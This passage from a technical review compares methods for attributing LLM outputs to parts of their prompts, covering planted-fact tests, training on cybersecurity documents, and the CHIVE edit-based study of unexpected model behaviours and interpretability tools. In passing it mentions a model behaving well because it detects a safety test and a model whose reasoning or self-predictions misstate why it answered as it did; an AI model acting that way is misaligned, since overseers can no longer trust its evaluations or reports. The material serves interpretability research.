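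| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

ABO was clearly better at choosing the last 5% to 10% of tokens, though some of this advantage may come from keeping the question. The task was multiple choice, so an accuracy of zero suggests that pruning with equal scores often removed the question or the answer options.

ABO needs the model's weights and a separate optimization for each output. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its scores vary between runs. ABO also measures what extra attention to a token could do, which may differ from what the original attention did.

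### When the model can answer from memory

A test with an invented password covers only facts that the model couldn't have learned elsewhere. Ordinary prompts contain many facts that are also in the training data, and removing one of these may change the model's output very little. Suppose a prompt includes a documentation page stating that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. A model that learned this in training might give the correct answer a probability of 0.95 with the page and 0.94 without it, so the page saves 0.02 bits. If the model had never seen the fact, removing the page might lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.10, so the page would save 3.2 bits.

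The model's memory works like a second copy of the page, but one that no mask can remove.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, treat this as a failure of attribution. They distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge it carries. They think a faithful method should rank a supporting passage the same whether or not the model has learned its contents.

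However, if influence means the effect of removing a passage, the low score is correct, because deleting the page leaves the answer almost unchanged. The page can still be relevant and support the answer, so a system that discards low-scoring documents could delete the page a reader needs to check the answer.

Changing a fact on the page, as with the year in the Cassini prompt, would show whether the model uses the page when it is present.

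### Rankings before and after training on the facts

Trinh and colleagues trained three open models on a set of cybersecurity documents to control what the models had learned. Training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any context from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. They then gave each of 1,987 questions a context of six passages, three from the training documents and three from related documents left out of training.

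The tests covered four attribution methods. ContextCite fits a linear surrogate, and AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring pieces. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the response with those of the context.

For each method, they compared the ranking of passages on the original model with the ranking on the trained one. They used rank-biased overlap, which takes the share of passages that two rankings have in common among the top one, top two, top three and so on, and adds these shares with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Agreement on the top passage therefore counts most, and identical rankings score 1.

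| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so TracLLM's rankings before and after training were hardly more alike than random ones. The same was true of AttriBoT's rankings on the two smaller models. The paper doesn't give this chance level, so its result looks less striking than it is.

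Learning the facts may not explain all of the change in rankings. Training can alter a model in other ways, and the rankings may be explaining different answers from the two versions. Training a model on unrelated documents would show how much the rankings change when it doesn't learn the facts. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM give more direct evidence that learning the facts had an effect. They generally fell after training, as expected if the model needed the passages less because it remembered the facts. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly.

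Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training documents. With AttriBoT, for example, they labeled a passage as new if it received more than one-sixth of the total positive score. All four methods performed close to chance (0.5), and the best result was 0.52.

This task was nearly impossible for removal-based scores because the test included only questions that the trained model answered correctly without any context. The model didn't need any of the six passages, so a low score couldn't separate the familiar ones from the new ones. The result shows that these scores can't identify where an answer came from when the model can answer from memory, but not how well they work when the model needs a new passage.

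The comparison between methods is less reliable. Trinh and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gained from the full context remained with only the top passages, and how much was lost without them. TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of nine cases. But for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM on Llama, all 18 of the underlying proportions match multiples of one-eighth, as they would if the full context had added only eight correct answers.

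Their results on TyDi QA are also puzzling. ContextCite had a top-1 drop of 64.23 on Llama, while AttriBoT had only 38.94. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on this measure if both score the same parts of the same prompts. Either AttriBoT's shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out missed many important passages, or the two methods ran under different conditions.

### How CHIVE measures the effect of an edit

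Planted facts have known effects, but they may be easier to find than the causes of ordinary behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, study behavior that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), comes from Anthropic and its Fellows Program. It works as follows:

1. Sample 30 responses to each prompt, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
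2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 look for an unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and write a yes/no question that detects it.
3. Have a Claude agent edit the prompt to test possible causes. It samples 30 new responses after each edit, and another model answers the same yes/no question for every response.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and keep only the well-supported cases.

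In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The table shows how often it made this kind of mistake after various edits:

| Version of the prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
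| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |

These measurements provide a reference answer for attribution, in which the parameter names should rank high and the rest of the script low. They also show that the error rate depends on the combination of the two names. Renaming "max" alone lowers the error rate by 70 points and renaming "min" alone lowers it by 80, but renaming both lowers it by only 84. If we treat the neutral names as interchangeable, a linear surrogate with equal weights would give "max" 37 points and "min" 47. This is a naturally occurring example of two words that are both needed, and leave-one-out scores both higher than a linear fit does.

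Karvonen and colleagues turn each edit into a claim that it would affect the behavior. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if by at most 15. One could test an attribution method by checking whether it scores the words changed in true claims higher than those changed in false ones. This test is demanding because the agent chose even the false claims' edits as plausible causes.

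Thirty responses per prompt are enough to determine the true labels. If a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect, a difference of 50 percentage points would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 edits. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reuses CHIVE with only ten responses per prompt, so a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. In a separate check in the CHIVE study, about 90% of the claims held up when another agent made the edit from a written description.

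Some causes don't correspond to any word in the prompt. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in only four when it was last. Its written reasoning mentioned the show's popularity rather than its position. Removing the title would stop the model from choosing the show, but wouldn't reveal that its position mattered. An attribution method also can't score words added by an edit, because they aren't in the original prompt.

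### What CHIVE found about interpretability tools

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes activations in words, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into features with short labels.

A separate language model read each conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true, either with or without one of the tools. The table shows the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, where random guesses would score 0.5:

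| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims. It also made Claude more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which lowered Claude's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

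The test may underestimate what the tools can do elsewhere. The forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, argues in a note that the tools are most likely to help when nobody can run a clean experiment, such as when a model behaves well because it has detected a safety test. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the result discouraging and recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive.

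The results give no direct evidence about LIME or leave-one-out, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter the prompt or the activations. Such methods could run the very experiment they were supposed to predict. A test could include LIME and leave-one-out by limiting them to deletions and having them predict the effects of rewording. They would also have to beat the score of about 0.81 that a strong language model achieves just by reading the conversation.

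The CHIVE study also includes a planted-cue test that would suit attribution methods. Each prompt contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and the model's answer agrees with it. In half the cases, removing the cue usually changes the answer, and in the other half the model gives the same answer without it. A method that always ranks the cue first would get a perfect score on an ordinary planted-word test, but here it would be wrong in about half the cases. Untrained Qwen3-8B made this mistake when asked about its own answers, almost always predicting that removing the cue would change them.

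### Methods that these tests leave out

None of the three studies tested a compression method, such as the bits-saved score, NCD, or the surprisal rankings in Selective Context, LLMLingua, LongLLMLingua and DAC. Shilpika and colleagues compared the bits-saved score with other methods, but not on prompts where the cause of the output was known.

Among surrogate methods, Zhang and colleagues tested AT2, and Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite. The CHIVE test included no surrogate methods. None of the three studies tested LIME itself, C-LIME, gSMILE, RoPE-LIME, LIME-LLM, Focus-LIME or ESCI.

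The password prompt would need changes to test the compression methods fairly:

- **Surprisal:** Because surprisal ignores the response, the test would need a second version with a different question, in which the message should rank low.
- **Bits saved:** The prompt would have to be much shorter to keep the number of passes manageable. Only "Yin" should count as a hit, because "Hagazin" occurs twice.
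- **NCD:** The planted text would have to change a longer answer, for example by telling the model to write in the style of a ship's log.
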